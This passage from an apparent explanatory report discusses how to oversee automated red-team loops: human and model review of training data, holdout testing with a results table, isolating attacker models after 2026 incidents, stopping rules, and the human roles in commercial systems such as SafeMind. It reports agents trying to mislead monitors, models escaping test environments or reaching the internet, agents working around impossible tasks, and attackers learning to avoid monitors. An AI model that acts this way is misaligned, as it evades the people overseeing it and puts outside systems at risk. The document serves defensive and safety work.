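Reading all 2,000 at one a minute would take 33 hours per round. A random sample of 50 would take less than an hour and have a 90% chance of including at least one of the leaks. If there were only five leaks, the chance would fall to 12%.

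The reviewer also has to recognise the error. A client's name in a calendar entry looks harmless to somebody who doesn't know that outsiders can see the calendar. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some valid warnings that a monitor had raised about training tasks. The company is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. During its overhaul in the spring, it required every repaired task to pass a new review before returning to training.

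A model can do most of the reading. Chen and colleagues' monitors checked every method before training, and an agent that later changed its code had to apply for approval again. A second monitor compared the code with the agent's written description and rejected methods whose description left out something important. This helps the human reviewer because the description is more likely to be accurate.

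But an attacker can also learn to get past an automated reviewer. If it learns which examples the reviewer rejects and can keep resubmitting, it can search for harmful examples that pass, just as it searches for attacks that fool the judge. The eight attempts to mislead Chen and colleagues' monitor came from agents that had not been trained to mislead it. A developer can reduce this risk by not telling the attacker why an example failed and by having a person read some of the examples that passed.

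### Testing with new attackers and with people

Both of those checks happen inside the loop and can share its blind spots. A test by a new attacker, or on questions the loop has never used, can reveal a defence that works only against its training opponent. The test stays informative only while nobody uses its results to choose what to train next.

In one small example, Skye and Eam had GPT-6.1 Sol repair the safety training of Google's Gemma 4 12B. The agent could test its candidates any number of times on 338 development questions, but Skye and Eam used the holdout set only after it had committed to a candidate. A separate model, GPT-6 Luna, graded every answer three times.

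The score rewarded five things, including avoiding harmful help and answering harmless questions. Whatever its score, a candidate was ineligible if it gave more harmful help than the starting model or raised wrongful refusals by more than 5 percentage points. The agent trained each candidate afresh from the starting model, so it had to carry over lessons rather than weights. It chose candidate 53, which it had trained on 1,098 distinct conversations. The holdout results were:

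| Measure | Google's release | Safety removed | Candidate 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |
| Judgments of harmful help | 26 of 663 | 470 of 663 | 1 of 663 |
| Judgments of wrongful refusal | 8 of 348 | 0 of 348 | 25 of 348 |

Candidate 53 met the refusal limit on the development questions but broke it on the holdout set. The combined score doesn't reflect this and is higher than that of Google's own release. Without the holdout set, Skye and Eam would have had no sign that the model had broken one of their rules.

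If the developer keeps sending the agent back to work until a candidate passes the holdout test, one may pass by luck. Suppose that every further candidate has a true refusal rate of 7% on harmless questions. The holdout set contains 116 such questions, so each candidate has about a 17% chance of refusing few enough to pass. If the agent can submit ten candidates, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 85%. The developer would then release a model that is no better than candidate 53, with a test result that wrongly indicates it is.

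Chen and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. They used their hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so they treated the Petri audits as the real test of those methods. A red-team developer likewise needs a new holdout set, or a new attacker, whenever the current one has influenced a decision.

Replacing tests is expensive, especially when people do the testing. The 430 hours that testers spent on one of Anthropic's biological-safety filters would cost about $65,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. Human testers are still worth paying for because they found kinds of attack that Anvil missed, but they don't need to test every round. A developer could use automated attackers during training and save human testers for versions it might release.

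The test can still fail if the new attacker is too similar to the original. A second attacker built from the same base model and seed prompts may leave the same attacks untried. Human testers can do the same if the developer always hires the same people.

### Limiting access to the attacker

Testing the defender does not contain the attacker. Limiting who can run the attacker and what it can reach guards against theft, misuse by staff and the attacker's own actions. OpenAI isolated GPT-Red, for example, and Anthropic's changes after the 2026 incidents show what such limits involve.

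Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It then moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier that looks for a model trying to escape or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks such actions before they happen, ends the task and alerts a person.

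Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep the test environment off the internet by default and to confirm this before every evaluation. It asked testers to first have the model try to break out, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment. The prompt should give the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim that there is no internet, which may turn out to be false and leave the model doubting what is real.

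Testers should also make sure that the task is possible, since agents that can't complete a task often look for a way around it. In a closed loop, an attacker that can no longer beat the defender is in much the same position, so successfully hardening the defender may make the attacker more likely to go outside the exercise.

If the attacker loses reward during training whenever a monitor catches it, it has a reason to get better at avoiding the monitor. Anthropic says it modified its classifier for training tasks to avoid encouraging this, but doesn't explain how.

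These limits take more time and staff than the other checks. Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, and at the end of August some were still waiting for a person to review them. In a broader security effort that began in April, before the incidents came to light, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. Reviewing alarms also takes time. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the 125,000 exchanges in a round like Diao and colleagues', someone has to examine 125 false alarms, which takes about 21 hours at ten minutes each.

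In its April effort to limit access, Anthropic reduced the number of accounts that could reach model weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, but it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies. The July incidents happened in one of these outside environments, where somebody had left internet access open. A developer that restricts access to its red-team model but shares it with a testing partner also depends on that partner's security.

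### Rules for stopping

A developer can set the conditions for ending a run before it starts, when nobody has yet invested in the result. The simplest rule is to stop when progress stops, which mainly saves money. In Chen and colleagues' week-long run on a model with 72 billion weights, the winning version appeared 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions was better. The 12 agents had eight GPUs each, so the last 80 hours took as many as 7,680 GPU-hours, or about $23,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

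Stopping the loop when progress levels off provides little safety. The seekers in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment learned to surf on boxes long after the game seemed to have settled, and an attacker that has stopped improving may already be too strong. To limit capability ratcheting, the loop also has to pause when the attacker's skill reaches a set ceiling. It should also pause if the attacker tries to escape, if the judge is changed without approval, or if the defender starts failing against old attacks.

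How much training a developer loses by stopping depends on which versions of the model it has saved. Anthropic gave up three days of training when it went back to an earlier version of Mythos Preview, a modest loss for removing an unwanted behavior. A developer without a saved version from before the problem would have to start again or continue with the faulty model.

A stopping rule fails if it measures the wrong thing or if nobody is willing to use it. A person who has to justify every interruption of an expensive run will tend to let it continue, so an automatic pause that requires approval to restart is safer. During its April security effort, Anthropic set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its earlier work. Similar restart criteria would suit a red-team loop, because a pause achieves little if the run resumes under the same conditions.

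### What commercial systems leave to people

Companies have begun to sell products based on these loops, and speed is a large part of the appeal. In September, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike (2026) announced SafeMind, which combines an attacking model called Red Tempest with a defending model called Blue Solano in a closed loop that "continuously pits the models against each other to improve". In the announcement, CrowdStrike promises defence "at machine speed" and doesn't mention a person approving anything between rounds.

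NVIDIA, which helped build SafeMind, describes a test of the loop in an isolated copy of its own computing infrastructure. The attacking agent carries out an intrusion, and the defending agent studies the recorded activity and writes detection rules. Automated checks reject rules that contain errors, rely on details such as one machine's address, or fail to detect the recorded attack. The system deploys the rules that pass, and the attacker tries again until it finds no further way in.

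People did most of their work before this loop began. NVIDIA's security experts reviewed the test environment and the attack paths for realism, and the automated checks apply standards that engineers would otherwise apply by hand. NVIDIA also recommends that experts control the scenarios, the limits on the agents and the use of the finished rules. But in its account of the launch, NVIDIA (2026) says the defending agent validates and promotes its own rules.

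The test results support checking those rules against new attacks. Eleven rules from the SafeMind configuration passed the automated replay of the recorded attack. NVIDIA then ran eight new attacks of the same general type, and six of the eleven rules detected none of them. The other five did well, and three of those met all of NVIDIA's quality standards and together caught all eight attacks. A rival system built on a leading general-purpose model did worse, with 25 of its 35 rules detecting nothing. The test covered only one type of scenario and included little ordinary traffic, so it is weak evidence about false alarms in a real company.

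The reliability of the loop's stopping rule also depends on how capable the attacker is. If the attacker gets stuck, as several did in the Go experiments, it will find no further way in, and the loop will end with the weakness still there.

CrowdStrike has so far been more cautious in what it sells than in its announcement. The company says SafeMind first became available through a consulting service in which Red Tempest reviews customers' code. CrowdStrike's experts confirm the findings and decide which are most urgent, and the customer's developers or a partner make any changes to the code. In a separate managed service, CrowdStrike says, experts set limits for the AI and validate its decisions.

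The company also presents its training data as the product of human expertise. CrowdStrike (2026) claims that front-line analysts label "every signal", but also that its products record trillions of events a day. Analysts can't label that many events individually, so most labels presumably come from rules or models that extend their judgments.

The main commercial and internal systems divide the work as follows:

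| System | What the agents do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMind, in NVIDIA's test | Attack, write rules, check them and put them into use | Review the environment and attack paths beforehand |
| SafeMind, in CrowdStrike's consulting service | Search code for weaknesses | Confirm findings, set priorities and change the code |
| Amazon's ATA | Attack a copy of the network and write rules | Approve each rule before live use |
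| Anthropic's Anvil | Search for jailbreaks | Suggest strategies and improve the classifiers |

CrowdStrike argues for speed because the fastest criminal intrusion it has recorded spread beyond the first machine in 27 seconds. Nobody can approve a response in that time, so the software has to be able to block an attack by itself. But a new rule that will stay in place for months can usually wait an hour for an engineer to read it, and Amazon has automated the attacks and the rule-writing while keeping human approval.
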